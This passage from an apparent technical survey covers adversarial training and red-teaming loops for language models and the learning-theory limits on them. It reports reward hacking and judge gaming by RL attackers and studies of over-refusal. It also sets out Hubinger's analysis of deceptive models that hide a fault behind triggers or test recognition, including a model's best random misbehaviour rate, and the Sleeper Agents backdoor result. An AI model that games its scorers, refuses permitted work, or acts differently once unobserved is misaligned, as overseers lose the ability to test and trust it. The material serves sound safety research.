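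Reinforcement learning adds to the danger because it rewards whatever output the scorer marks as a success. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this went wrong, or could have, at an Australian bank. In one task, the attacker had to hide a given piece of personal information in a text so that a detector would miss it. The detector also finds nothing if the attacker leaves the information out, so the system gives credit only if the information is present.

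The other problem was that the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes credited an attack for the wrong failure. In an invented example, the attacker is supposed to obtain a cake recipe, the reply reveals someone's phone number instead, and the judge records a success. Liu and colleagues picked out 274 recorded successes whose explanations suggested this mistake. One of the researchers reviewed each case by hand and found that none of the attacks had achieved its goal. A different judging model rejected 223 of the 274. Because the cases were chosen for being suspicious, they don't give an error rate, and they don't show that the attacker had learned to cause the errors.

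There is some evidence that using a single narrow scorer increases reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving the goal. In early experiments for *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), attackers trained directly on the output of one automatic detector did this more and produced simpler attacks. Developers can block the tricks they know about, as *GPT-Red* (2026) does by rejecting attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation.

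The learner can also game the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that automatically rewrote an AI agent's instructions to raise its score. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the program had the agent open every explanation with a stock passage full of them. This raised the score, although the passage added nothing. The developers had adjusted the judge until it agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time on a small set of cases, but it agreed only 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set.

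### Why a model must not refuse everything

A false alarm can contradict another constraint only if some constraint requires the chatbot to do more than refuse. If the specification only forbids harmful replies, a chatbot that refuses everything satisfies it. The problem is then never unrealisable, and each false alarm pushes the learner further towards refusing.

Unlike SKETCH, some uses of CEGIS have only a partial specification, which forbids some behaviour but doesn't require any. A program that did nothing would then pass. Jha and Seshia therefore let the learner request positive examples as well as counterexamples. A positive example is a behaviour of a correct program. A consistent learner must propose a program that includes this behaviour, so the program that does nothing is ruled out.

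For a chatbot, a positive example is a harmless request paired with a helpful reply. The performance measure J already discourages needless refusals, but a learner can accept a lower J to satisfy one more safety constraint. It must still satisfy every positive example on the list.

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) gave two small Llama models 5,000 jailbreak prompts, collected 64 replies to each, and kept the prompts that sometimes drew a harmful reply. They then trained each model on the harder half of these prompts, using its own safe replies as the target answers. On one test, successful attacks fell from 11.5 to 2.1 per cent for the larger model and from 20.1 to 1.1 per cent for the smaller. But the models also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. They refused 14 to 22 per cent of these before training and 80 to 94 per cent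 afterwards.

Mixing in an equal number of harmless jailbreak-like prompts with helpful replies brought those refusals down to between 49 and 73 per cent, still far above their original level, and successful attacks rose again by two or three percentage points. The choice of harmless examples also matters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took innocent phrases from the harmful training prompts and built harmless requests around them. These reduced needless refusals much more than a general collection of harmless instructions did, presumably because they were closer to the boundary the model had to learn.

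Over-refusal tests are used to find the opposite failure, harmless requests that the model refuses. A loop needs them alongside its attacks because how often a model refuses harmless requests doesn't predict how often it complies with harmful ones, or vice versa. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation between the two rates across 21 openly available models, most of them from older generations. Airavata refused 40.7 per cent of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7 per cent of harmful ones. Both figures were below 1 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B, so at least on that test, a model could keep both rates low.

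Leading models differed even more on biology in May 2026. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts in matched sets of three. Each set posed much the same task for a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, and one from a toxin or a tightly controlled pathogen. Outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. Grok 4.20 was best at telling the risk levels apart but had only the seventh-highest refusal rate, so models that refused more often were not necessarily better at judging risk.

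Even in the riskiest group of prompts, the right answer isn't always clear. One prompt asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. Half of the 18 models in one part of the analysis responded to this group with caveats followed by partial help. A test that counts only refusals would record this as plain compliance.

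## What the attacker can and cannot find

Even with a perfect specification, the learner corrects only the failures its oracle finds. Once the oracle stops finding failures, what developers can conclude about untried inputs depends on how it searched.

### Four strengths of oracle

A bounded verifier falls between a falsifier and a verifier in strength. It finds a counterexample whenever one exists below some fixed size, but does not check for larger ones. Engineers use it when a full check would take too long. Bounded model checking, for instance, searches for a faulty run of a design among all runs up to a certain length. The strongest oracle is a verifier that always returns the worst violation, as in the repair algorithm of Boetius and colleagues.

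The earlier task of finding c shows the differences. The candidate 11 fails at x = 4, 5 and 6.

| Oracle | How it checks c = 11 | What it returns | What finding nothing would prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifier | tries three inputs at random | 4, 5, 6 or nothing | nothing |
| Bounded verifier | tries every x up to 3 | nothing | the candidate is correct up to x = 3 |
| Verifier | tries inputs until one fails or none is left | 4, 5 or 6 | the candidate is correct |
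| Worst-violation verifier | tries every x and compares the shortfalls | 5 | the candidate is correct |

The bounded verifier's only advantage over the falsifier is in what it proves. It can never find the fault in 11, but the random attacker finds it in about two rounds out of three. Developers who can run both therefore have reason to do so.

The two full verifiers prove the same thing when they find no violation, but returning the worst violation can reduce the number of rounds, as in the search for c. The choice can matter much more with continuous weights, because a verifier that stops at the first violation can keep the loop running forever.

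### Small counterexamples and capped ones

Jha and Seshia asked whether some kinds of counterexample let a learner solve problems that it couldn't solve with others. They number every possible behaviour of a program, for example in order of length, so the candidate and the target become sets of numbers. The learner receives positive examples as well as counterexamples. It can solve a family of problems if it eventually settles on the right target for every member of the family, whichever valid examples and counterexamples it gets.

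Their Theorem 5.1 shows that an oracle which always returns the smallest counterexample doesn't enlarge the set of problems a learner can solve, because the learner can find the smallest one for itself. A short failing run is still easier to interpret than a long one.

Suppose the target is the even numbers, the candidate is every number from 4 upwards, and the oracle returns 17 as a counterexample. The learner queries the oracle on candidates that contain a single number, in increasing order. The candidate {4} passes and {5} fails, so 5 is the smallest counterexample. This takes at most one extra query for each member of the candidate up to 17, and the learner stores only one extra number. A learner that works with smallest counterexamples can therefore work with arbitrary ones by shrinking each of them first.

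The theorem is about what a learner can eventually solve, not the time its extra questions take. It also relies on an oracle that answers questions about any candidate the learner makes up. The "smallest" counterexample is defined by an order fixed in advance, whereas the worst violation depends on the candidate, so the theorem doesn't show how much worst violations help the learner.

Theorem 5.2 concerns an oracle that returns only counterexamples below a fixed size. This restriction can't make the learner more powerful, because a learner with an unrestricted oracle could ignore the larger counterexamples, but it can make the learner less powerful. Jha and Seshia's proof uses a family in which each target consists of all the numbers above some threshold, with no limit on how high the threshold can be. Suppose the cap is 100, and compare the targets "every number above 500" and "every number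 above 800". Both exclude every number below 100, so whatever the learner proposes, the capped oracle can return the same counterexamples for both targets. If the learner proposes "every number above 500", the oracle returns nothing, whether the proposal is exactly right or wrong about 501 to 800.

In this family, though, the positive examples alone reveal the threshold, since the smallest of them is always one above it. The example shows only that capped counterexamples can't distinguish the targets. In a different family, the cap does reduce the learner's power. Let one target permit every number, and let each of the others forbid exactly one. With an unrestricted verifier, the learner proposes "every number". If the verifier returns nothing, the learner is right. Otherwise it returns the forbidden number, which identifies the target. With a cap of 100, the verifier also returns nothing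 when the forbidden number is 5,000. Positive examples don't help, because the learner can't distinguish a forbidden number from one that hasn't come up yet. If it ever settles on "every number", it could be wrong about an unseen number above the cap, but if it never does, it fails on the target that permits everything.

Tests of language models often have a cap of this kind, on the length of a prompt or the number of turns in a conversation. A red team that ends every conversation after 20 turns can't distinguish a chatbot that never fails from one that behaves identically until turn 30 and then fails. It also can't search everything below its own cap. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads), there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the size of the input space as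 one reason searching for bad inputs may never be thorough enough to catch all catastrophic behaviour. The red team is therefore a falsifier with a cap, which is weaker than a bounded verifier.

A cap on input size does no harm if every faulty candidate fails on at least one input within the cap. Solar-Lezama's routine for removing an element from a linked list probably meets this condition, because a mistake in it would show up on a short list. The condition is harder to defend for a chatbot, since a user can build up to a request over many turns.

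### When the oracle searches a smaller area than the attacker

An oracle may also search too close to the ordinary data. Suppose the model that must label temperatures of 38.0 °C and above as fever has only one training reading, 37.8. The attacker can shift a reading by up to 0.2 degrees, but the oracle only checks shifts of up to 0.1. It therefore examines readings from 37.7 to 37.9, where thresholds of 38.0 and 38.1 give the same answers. The attacker can move the reading to 38.0, which a model with a threshold of 38.1 gets wrong.

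Gourdeau and colleagues prove that more data can't, in general, make up for a verifier that checks a smaller neighbourhood than the attacker can reach. Their learner receives randomly drawn examples and can ask an oracle whether its current model is right on every input within a distance λ of any one of them. The oracle confirms this or returns a counterexample, so it is a verifier for that neighbourhood. The attacker can alter an input by up to a distance ρ. If λ is smaller than ρ, then for many classes of model no learner can be robust on every possible distribution of data, however many examples it draws or questions it asks.

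The proof uses strings of bits, with distance measured by the number of bits flipped. The attacker can flip up to three bits, and the oracle checks up to two. The true rule is one of two: the first outputs 1 if the first three bits are all 1, and the second outputs 1 if the first four are. Every data point is the all-zeros string. Flipping up to two of its bits never makes either rule output 1, so the oracle gives the same answers whichever rule is true. With three flips the attacker can reach 1110…0, where the first rule outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. If a coin toss decides which rule is true, then whatever the learner's model outputs on that string, it is wrong within the attacker's reach at least half the time.

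The same reasoning applies to any class containing two rules that agree everywhere near some input but disagree somewhere farther away. The obstacle disappears when λ equals ρ, and in that case Gourdeau and colleagues give an efficient method for learning rules that require certain bits to have certain values, under any distribution.

A data set that contains only one string is artificial, but *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) shows that learning can be very hard on an ordinary distribution too. When all strings are equally likely and the learner has only random examples, the number of examples it needs to learn rules like the two above grows exponentially with the number of bits the attacker may flip. For example, a rule that requires 20 particular bits to be 1 holds for about one random string in a million, so a learner could see thousands of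 strings, all labelled 0, and still know almost nothing about which bits matter. Letting the learner ask for the labels of nearby strings doesn't remove the exponential growth.

These results use the exact definition of robustness. Under the constant definition, a learner that knows the attacker's radius already knows all the right answers and only has to find where its model's answers differ. Developers who train image classifiers within a fixed pixel bound are in roughly this position. Chatbot developers are worse off because a slight edit can change the right answer, and they have no list of the edits users will make.

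### What a clean run of random tests is worth

If the tests are random draws from the inputs that the model will meet in use, a run without failures has a precise statistical value. Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of those inputs. The chance that n independent draws all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). This equals 5 per cent when pn is about 3. So after n tests without a failure, developers can say with 95 per cent confidence that

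p < 3/n

If 10,000 tests find no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.03 per cent. If the true rate were above that bound, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

A chatbot that holds ten million conversations a day would still fail 3,000 times a day at a rate of 0.03 per cent. Developers would need three billion clean tests to lower the bound to one in a billion. The judge's errors also weaken the bound. The automated check that Timm and colleagues tested missed 23.6 per cent of successful attacks, and if a judge missed that share of failures at random, the bound would rise from 3/n to about 3.9/n. Each round also needs new tests, because a clean run on prompts that developers have already trained on is little evidence about other prompts.

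The bound covers only inputs drawn from the tested distribution, not inputs that somebody chooses. If ordinary users hit a fault once in a million requests, 10,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knows the fault can trigger it every time.

Whether a low failure rate is low enough depends on how often developers use the model and how many failures they can survive. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, treats the case in which a single unacceptable action would be too many. Suppose the model has behaved acceptably in n training steps and will take m steps in deployment, all of them independent and with the same failure rate. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in deployment is

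m / (n + m + 1)

After 10,000 clean steps, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 per cent over the next 100 steps, 50 per cent over the next 10,000, and 99 per cent over the next million. Deployment is therefore fairly safe only while it is much shorter than training, and developers rarely intend it to be. Hubinger considers the starting assumption pessimistic, because one might expect random failures to be rare from the start. The risk is also much lower if developers can tolerate one failure but not two. On the same assumptions, the chance of two or more failures in the 100 steps after 10,000 clean ones is about 1 in 10,000.

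### A guarantee against one attacker

Adversarial training normally uses an attacker to search for failures, and the 3/n bound doesn't apply to inputs the attacker fails to find. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) shows what a learner can still guarantee. The attacker in the paper receives a model and a correctly labelled example and returns an altered version of the example. It may act at random and may miss alterations that would succeed. The paper measures a model's error as the probability that it misclassifies this attacker's altered version of a fresh example. A perfect attack oracle would support a guarantee against every allowed alteration, but the paper notes that such an oracle is usually impractical to build.

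The learner changes its model only when an attack succeeds, and it stops when one version has survived enough attacks in a row. The method assumes that some model in the hypothesis class resists this attacker completely, and that the number of corrections the learner can need is limited. This limit makes the stopping rule trustworthy because each new version is another chance for a bad model to survive by luck, so the required run of failed attacks must be longer when there may be many versions.

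For example, suppose the learner needs at most 10 corrections, so there are at most 11 versions. The developers want an error rate of at most 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A version with a higher error rate has at most a 0.99⁵⁴⁰ chance, about 0.44 per cent, of withstanding 540 attacks. Even if all 11 versions were that bad, the chance that any of them withstood the attacks would be below 5 per cent. The developers can therefore accept the first version that withstands 540 attacks on fresh examples, using fewer than 6,000 attacks in total.

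The guarantee covers future attacks by the same attacker, provided that it doesn't learn or change its method. It can still tailor each attack to the model it is attacking, because that model is one of its inputs. A stronger attacker might succeed far more often against the same model. The attacker in *IH-Challenge* has fixed weights, so it fits the theorem's conditions more closely than the attacker in *MART*, which Ge and colleagues retrained between rounds.

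Ordinary adversarial training lacks even this limited guarantee. Montasser and colleagues note that nobody had proved it produces models that resist future attacks by the attacker used in training, and that in earlier experiments deep networks often failed to. Their own method is more elaborate, and they concede that it may not be easy to implement yet. They see speed as its practical benefit, because it offers a general way to turn any new attack into a defence against that attack, though developers would still have to know about the attack first.

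### Failures that no tester can trigger

Some failures may be out of reach for any practical attacker. Hubinger discusses an example from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who proposed using adversarial training to prevent catastrophic behaviour. RSA-2048 is a number 617 digits long, published as a challenge to anyone who could find the two primes that multiply to give it. Nobody had published the answer when Hubinger wrote. Now imagine a model that behaves well unless its input contains those two primes. The argument runs as follows:

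1. Adversarial training corrects a model only on inputs that the adversary can produce.
2. Some conditions are far easier to check than to bring about.
3. A model could behave acceptably except when such a condition holds.
4. The condition could come to hold after the model's release.
5. Adversarial training could therefore continue until every attack fails, and still leave a model that will later misbehave.

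The first premise follows from the method. The second is well known in cryptography. A computer can multiply two primes of this size in a fraction of a second, but finding them from their product is extremely hard. So an adversary that fully understood how the model works still could not write down the input that triggers the failure. The fourth premise holds as long as somebody eventually publishes the primes and they reach the model.

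Premise 3 is the most open to dispute. It clearly describes something possible, but training doesn't directly reward a behaviour that never occurs during training. Hubinger is concerned about a deceptive model, one that has its own goal and behaves well in training so that the training won't change it. Such a model would have a reason to look for signs that training was over, and a sign that testers couldn't fake would be the most useful to it. Hubinger thinks the question of why training would ever produce such a model is complicated and doesn't try to settle it there. The argument therefore shows that a loop can end this way, but not how likely that is.

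The counterexample exists, and a verifier with unlimited computing power would return it. A real tester could at least prove that it exists, since mathematicians know that RSA-2048 isn't prime. Hubinger also describes a harder case, in which nobody knows whether any input meets the condition. A tester who suspected such a model couldn't prove that it could fail.

### Attacking with descriptions

Christiano's remedy is to make the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input instead of producing one. For example, it can describe "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer estimates whether the model would behave unacceptably in the situation described, and training penalises the model accordingly. Christiano requires that it be reasonably easy for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and easy for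 the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model would misbehave, if one exists.

Without some restriction, the first requirement fails. An adversary could submit "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", and no model could pass, because the description already contains the failure. Christiano would exclude descriptions of this kind. Hubinger prefers to allow them and to weight each description by how likely it is to come true. The penalty is then based on the description α for which this product is largest:

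P(α comes true in deployment) × P(the model misbehaves, given α)

If the factors have a 1 per cent chance of reaching the model, and the model would then have a 90 per cent chance of misbehaving, the product is 0.9 per cent. The product is close to zero for any description that no real input is likely to fit.

Most of the difficulty now falls on the overseer, which must judge how the model would act on an input that nobody can give the model. The overseer needs a good estimate of which situations will arise after release, and it must be able to examine the model's internal workings to predict what the model would do in them. Hubinger concludes that the whole approach relies on transparency, meaning methods that reveal a model's knowledge, its objective, and which features of a situation its behaviour depends on.

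The proposed overseer is also built from the model, for example by letting a person consult many copies of it, so if the model is deceptive, the overseer may be too. Hubinger suggests building the overseer from an earlier version that the developers already trust, and checking the model often enough that it never gets far ahead of that version. If a check found unacceptable behaviour, the developers could search back through the saved versions to find where it first appeared, and retrain from just before that point.

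The condition Hubinger considers most critical is that training can reach a model that is capable, acceptable and transparent enough to show that it is acceptable. An overseer can reject a bad model simply by remaining unsure about it, but to accept a good one it has to become confident that nothing is wrong. If training can't reach a model that meets the condition, the loop will reject every candidate, including the safe ones. A learner trained against the overseer's estimates may also learn to satisfy them while the fault remains.

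Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have looked for ways to estimate the probability of rare behaviour without finding an input that produces it. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores this approach and identifies deceptive models as a particularly dangerous case for adversarial training. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) turned the problem into a measurable task. Given a language model, an input distribution and a target token, the aim is to estimate how often the model will output that token, even when it does so too rarely for random sampling to detect.

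The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares two ways to estimate the probability of a rare output. Importance sampling looks for inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects for having favoured them. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates from it how likely the rare output is. Both did better than plain random sampling. Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two, but it needs inputs that bring the model close to the behaviour, so it would be of little use for the RSA-2048 trigger. Activation extrapolation doesn't need such inputs.

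### Hidden triggers and the recognition of tests

Researchers can study hidden triggers by building them into models instead of waiting for one to arise. Hubinger discusses this approach in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI risk. It involves creating models with a known fault to learn how the fault comes about and whether anything removes it. One example is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from the AI company Anthropic.

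In *Sleeper Agents*, researchers tested adversarial training on a model they had trained to repeat a hostile phrase whenever the prompt contained a particular marker. Attackers found prompts without the marker that also drew out the phrase, and the researchers trained the model against those. The model stopped repeating the phrase in response to prompts of that kind, but it still did so when the marker was present. The training had made it better at recognising its trigger. Every counterexample was real and every correction was right, but the corrections removed only the failures that had made the fault visible.

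The experiment shows that adversarial training can leave a hidden fault in place and make it harder to notice. The researchers inserted this fault themselves, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training creates such faults. The trigger was also much easier to produce than the factors of RSA-2048, since anyone who knew the marker could have typed it.

A model doesn't need a secret marker if it can tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves well in tests because it recognises them, those tests can support a 3/n bound only on its failure rate in further tests. Hubinger notes that a statistical guarantee for deployment would seem to require that the model can't detect any difference between testing and deployment, and that this is especially hard to achieve if the model is looking for one. The date is an obvious clue, because a model trained on text from the web can tell roughly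 when that text ends.

Continuing to train the model after release doesn't remove the difference between tests and the real world. Developers can correct an unacceptable action in a test, but some real-world actions can't be undone, and a deceptive model would wait for a chance to take one of those. Hubinger suggests finding out what the model believes about the differences, and using the model only in situations it couldn't distinguish from training. This again depends on reading the model's beliefs reliably.

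If the model can't tell training from deployment, it may still misbehave at random, hoping it isn't being tested. Hubinger works out the best strategy for a model that gains only if it gets through n training steps without misbehaving and then misbehaves at least once in m deployment steps. It would choose a failure rate that gives it, after passing training, an m/(n + m) chance of misbehaving at least once in deployment. With 10,000 training steps and 100 deployment steps, this is about 1 per cent, almost the same as for a model that fails by accident. But the harm could be greater, because a deceptive model might choose to misbehave mainly on the inputs that matter most.

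## How many corrections a class of models can need

Even with a correct specification and a verifier that never misses a failure, the loop may need as few as one correction or more than anyone could carry out. The number depends on how the learner picks its next candidate and on the hypothesis class, the set of models it can pick from.

### Halving the survivors

Suppose the hypothesis class is finite and at least one model in it is correct. A consistent learner never returns to a rejected candidate, so with N candidates it needs at most N − 1 corrections. It can often succeed with far fewer if it chooses its candidates well.

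A threshold rule t on the whole numbers from 1 to 1,023 labels an input "high" if it is at least t and "low" otherwise. There are 1,024 such rules, with t from 1 to 1,024, and one of them is the target. One learner starts at t = 1 and always proposes the lowest threshold that fits the counterexamples so far. If the target is 1,024 and the verifier always returns the smallest failing input, each correction raises the threshold by one, so the learner needs 1,023 corrections.

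Another learner gives each input the label chosen by a majority of the surviving rules, which are those that agree with every counterexample so far. At the start, the majority label switches from low to high at 512 (counting a tie as high). If the verifier returns 700 as an input that should be low, the 700 rules that labelled it high are removed and 324 survive. Each correction removes at least half of the surviving rules, because at least half gave the wrong label. Their number therefore falls from 1,024 to at most 512, then at most 256, and reaches 1 after at most ten corrections. In general, this halving method needs at most log₂ N corrections for N rules.

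A vote among thresholds always produces another threshold, but Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* that a vote in other classes may produce a rule outside the class.

### What a helpful teacher would need

Jha and Seshia look for a lower limit. Imagine a teacher who knows the target and chooses examples that identify it as quickly as possible. The teaching dimension of a class C is the number of examples this teacher needs for the hardest target:

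TD(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest list of labelled examples that only c fits)

The teaching dimension of the 1,024 thresholds is 2. To teach t = 700, the teacher shows that 699 is low and 700 is high. Jha and Seshia prove that a loop needs at least as many examples as the teaching dimension, since a loop that identified every target with fewer would give the teacher a shorter list. They also prove that solving the problem with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. The hard part is finding the smallest set of examples that together rule out every wrong candidate.

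The lower limit set by the teaching dimension counts only examples, but a learner also gains information when a verifier accepts its proposal. Suppose the earlier family, in which one rule permits every number and each of the others forbids exactly one, is restricted to the numbers from 1 to 100. It then has 101 rules. To show that nothing is forbidden, a teacher has to present all 100 numbers, so the teaching dimension is 100, the maximum for a class of 101 rules. But a learner with a verifier needs at most one correction, because it can start by proposing that every number is permitted, and any counterexample must be the forbidden number. The lower limit therefore applies when the examples alone have to identify the target, as they must when the oracle is a falsifier.

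### Mistake trees

In 1987 Nick Littlestone found the exact number of mistakes that an adversary can force. In his setting the adversary names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the true label. The adversary may reveal any label as long as some rule in the class fits everything revealed so far. Here is its plan for four thresholds, t = 1 to 4, on the inputs 1 to 3:

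```
                    input 2
                low /     \ high
                   /       \
            input 3         input 1
         low /   \ high  low /   \ high
        t = 4    t = 3   t = 2    t = 1
```

The adversary starts at the top and asks about input 2. If the learner predicts high, the adversary reveals that the label is low and moves left to input 3. If the learner predicts low, the adversary reveals that the label is high and moves right to input 1. It contradicts the learner again at the second input, so the learner makes two mistakes whatever it predicts. The adversary ends at a threshold that fits both labels it revealed.

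The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind in which every path from top to bottom fits some rule in the class. A tree of depth d ends in 2ᵈ different rules, so the dimension of a class of N rules is at most log₂ N. Thresholds reach this bound, with dimension 2 for four thresholds and 10 for 1,024.

A learner can also limit its mistakes to the Littlestone dimension. For each input, it splits the surviving rules into those that say high and those that say low, and predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. If both groups had the same dimension as the full surviving set, joining their trees under this input would make a tree one level deeper than that dimension allows. So every wrong prediction leaves a set of rules with a lower dimension. This method is called the Standard Optimal Algorithm, and no learner can guarantee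 fewer mistakes, as *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) explains.

In the synthesis loop, the learner submits its predictions for all inputs at once, and the verifier picks one that is wrong. Each counterexample counts as one mistake. According to Braverman and colleagues, the Littlestone dimension is therefore also the fewest rounds the learner can guarantee against the least helpful verifier, as long as its predictions don't have to match a model in the class.

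The dimension can be far below log₂ N. The family of rules that forbid at most one number has dimension 1, even if it covers all the whole numbers and is therefore infinite.

### Thresholds on a continuous line

Ordinary learning theory uses a different measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. It is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible combination, and it governs how many random examples a learner needs. For thresholds on the real line it is 1, because a threshold can label any single input either way, but no threshold labels the smaller of two inputs high and the larger one low. A modest number of random examples is therefore enough to find a threshold that is right on most new inputs.

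The same class of thresholds has infinite Littlestone dimension. Suppose the threshold lies between 0 and 1. The adversary asks about ½, then about ¼ or ¾ depending on the label it has just revealed, then about the middle of the interval that remains. Some interval of possible thresholds always remains, so the adversary can continue forever. It picks every input from this shrinking interval, where random inputs rarely land.

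Gourdeau and colleagues observe that each new counterexample in this sequence takes one more binary digit to write down, which no real attacker could keep up indefinitely. They therefore study an attacker with limited precision, whose counterexamples count only if the candidate and the true rule disagree on everything within a distance τ of them. For thresholds on the interval from 0 to B, the Littlestone dimension is then log₂(B/τ) − 1, rounded down. With B = 1, the dimension is 8 when τ is one thousandth and 18 when τ is one millionth, so an attacker with a thousand times the precision can force only ten more mistakes.

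### Learning with a perfect attack oracle

Montasser and colleagues connect these dimensions to adversarial training. Besides their guarantee against a single attacker, they also prove one against every allowed alteration, assuming a perfect attack oracle. Given a model and a labelled example, this oracle either confirms that the model is right on every allowed alteration of the example or returns one that it gets wrong. The learner can find out about the perturbation set only through the oracle's answers.

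The central theorem is that a class is robustly learnable in this setting if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. "Robustly learnable" means that, for any perturbation set and data distribution, a limited number of examples and queries is enough to find a model with low robust error. The robust error is the share of new examples for which the model gets at least one allowed alteration wrong.

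To prove the "if" half, they give an algorithm called CycleRobust:

1. Collect m labelled examples. Start with an empty list of counterexamples and a learner that has a limit on its total number of mistakes, such as the Standard Optimal Algorithm.
2. Send the current model and the first example to the oracle.
3. If the oracle returns an altered input that the model gets wrong, add it to the list with the original example's label, and update the model at once.
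4. Do the same with each of the remaining examples.
5. If the model changed at any point during this pass, begin another pass through all m examples. Otherwise stop and return the model.

One pass isn't enough because a correction made for the last example may make the model fail on the first. After a pass without corrections, the model is right on every allowed alteration of every training example.

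Let d be the Littlestone dimension. Each correction is a mistake by the learner, so there are at most d of them. Every pass except the last contains at least one correction, so there are at most d + 1 passes and m(d + 1) queries. (Montasser and colleagues give the limit as md, which leaves out the final pass.)

The model must also withstand attacks on new examples. At most d of the training examples led to a correction, and running CycleRobust on those alone would have produced the same model. At least half of the sample therefore had no influence on the model and serves as a fresh test, which the model has passed. From this, Montasser and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

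robust error ≤ 2/(m − 2d) × (d ln 4 + ln(1/δ))

The term d ln 4 accounts for the many ways the influential examples could be spread through the sample. For the 1,024 thresholds, d is 10. The formula requires 3,392 examples to bring the robust error down to 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. CycleRobust then makes at most 37,312 queries, and at most ten of them lead to a correction.

The number of examples that another of their algorithms needs depends on the VC dimension and a related quantity instead of the Littlestone dimension, which helps when the VC dimension is much smaller. But the upper bound on its number of queries grows exponentially with those two quantities and still increases with the Littlestone dimension.

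For the "only if" half, Montasser and colleagues tell the learner the exact distribution of unaltered examples, so more data can't help. They then pick the perturbation set at random from a collection built from thresholds in the class. With k thresholds, the learner needs at least ½ log₂(k − 1) queries to work out which set it faces. For a class of 1,024 thresholds, this is about five queries, half the class's Littlestone dimension. The lower bound is much weaker for classes in general, because a Littlestone dimension of one million guarantees only 19 thresholds, and hence about two queries. They leave open whether every class needs a number of queries proportional to its dimension. But the bound still grows with the dimension, so no fixed number of queries is enough when the dimension is infinite.

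The guarantee for CycleRobust assumes the problem is realisable, which here means that some model in the class has zero robust error. The earlier fever example breaks this assumption because the labels carried over from its two readings conflict. The oracle can then find a failure in any model, so CycleRobust never completes a clean pass.

For such cases, Montasser and colleagues give an algorithm that guarantees a robust error of at most twice the lowest in the class, plus a small margin. If the best model fails on 10 per cent of examples, the guaranteed limit is slightly above 20 per cent. A more elaborate method can get as close to the best model's error as developers like, but the limit on its number of queries grows exponentially with the number of examples.

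### When the learner knows the perturbation set

Thresholds on the real line are learnable if the learner knows the perturbation set, but not if the set is unknown. When the set is known, any class with finite VC dimension is learnable. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) shows that bagging, which trains several models on random resamplings of the data and takes their vote, needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension. The best earlier bound was exponential. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, for any known perturbation set, the best robust learner needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning does.

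Both results are about the amount of data. The learner must still work out which alterations break a given model, and that may take far too much computation. It need not for halfspaces, which are rules that multiply each input number by a weight, add up the results and output "high" if the total is positive. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020), by Montasser, Goel, Diakonikolas and Srebro, gives an efficient robust learner for realisable problems. It requires a procedure to tell whether a point lies in the perturbation set and, if not, find a flat boundary between the point and the set.

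Their learner is based on the ellipsoid method, which treats each choice of weights as a point in space. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains every correct choice, and proposes the point at its centre. If the oracle returns a counterexample, the correct choices all lie on one side of a flat cut through the centre. The learner discards the other side, draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half, and proposes the new centre.

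With two weights, each counterexample shrinks the ellipse to about 77 per cent of its previous area. With 100 weights, each one shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by only half a per cent, but that proportion is still fixed. If all the numbers have finite precision and a correct choice exists, the correct choices fill at least some minimum volume. The ellipsoid can't become smaller than that, so the loop must stop. The limit on the number of counterexamples grows only polynomially with the number of weights and the number of bits in each.

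Gourdeau and colleagues use the Perceptron, an early learning rule, to get a different limit. The Perceptron corrects a halfspace by adding each misclassified input to its weights or subtracting it from them. Against an attacker with precision τ, on inputs of length at most B, it makes at most B²/τ² mistakes. This bound doesn't depend on the number of weights, but it rises steeply as τ shrinks. With B = 1 and τ = 0.001, it is a million.

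### A network with a billion weights

A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. By the halving argument, it needs at most 16 billion corrections. That is far fewer than trying the settings one by one, but still too many to be practical. At one correction a second, the loop could run for about 500 years. If d were 16 billion, CycleRobust would need about 4.5 trillion labelled examples for a robust error of 1 per cent, and up to 7 × 10²² queries. The learner would also have to take a vote among more networks than any computer could store.

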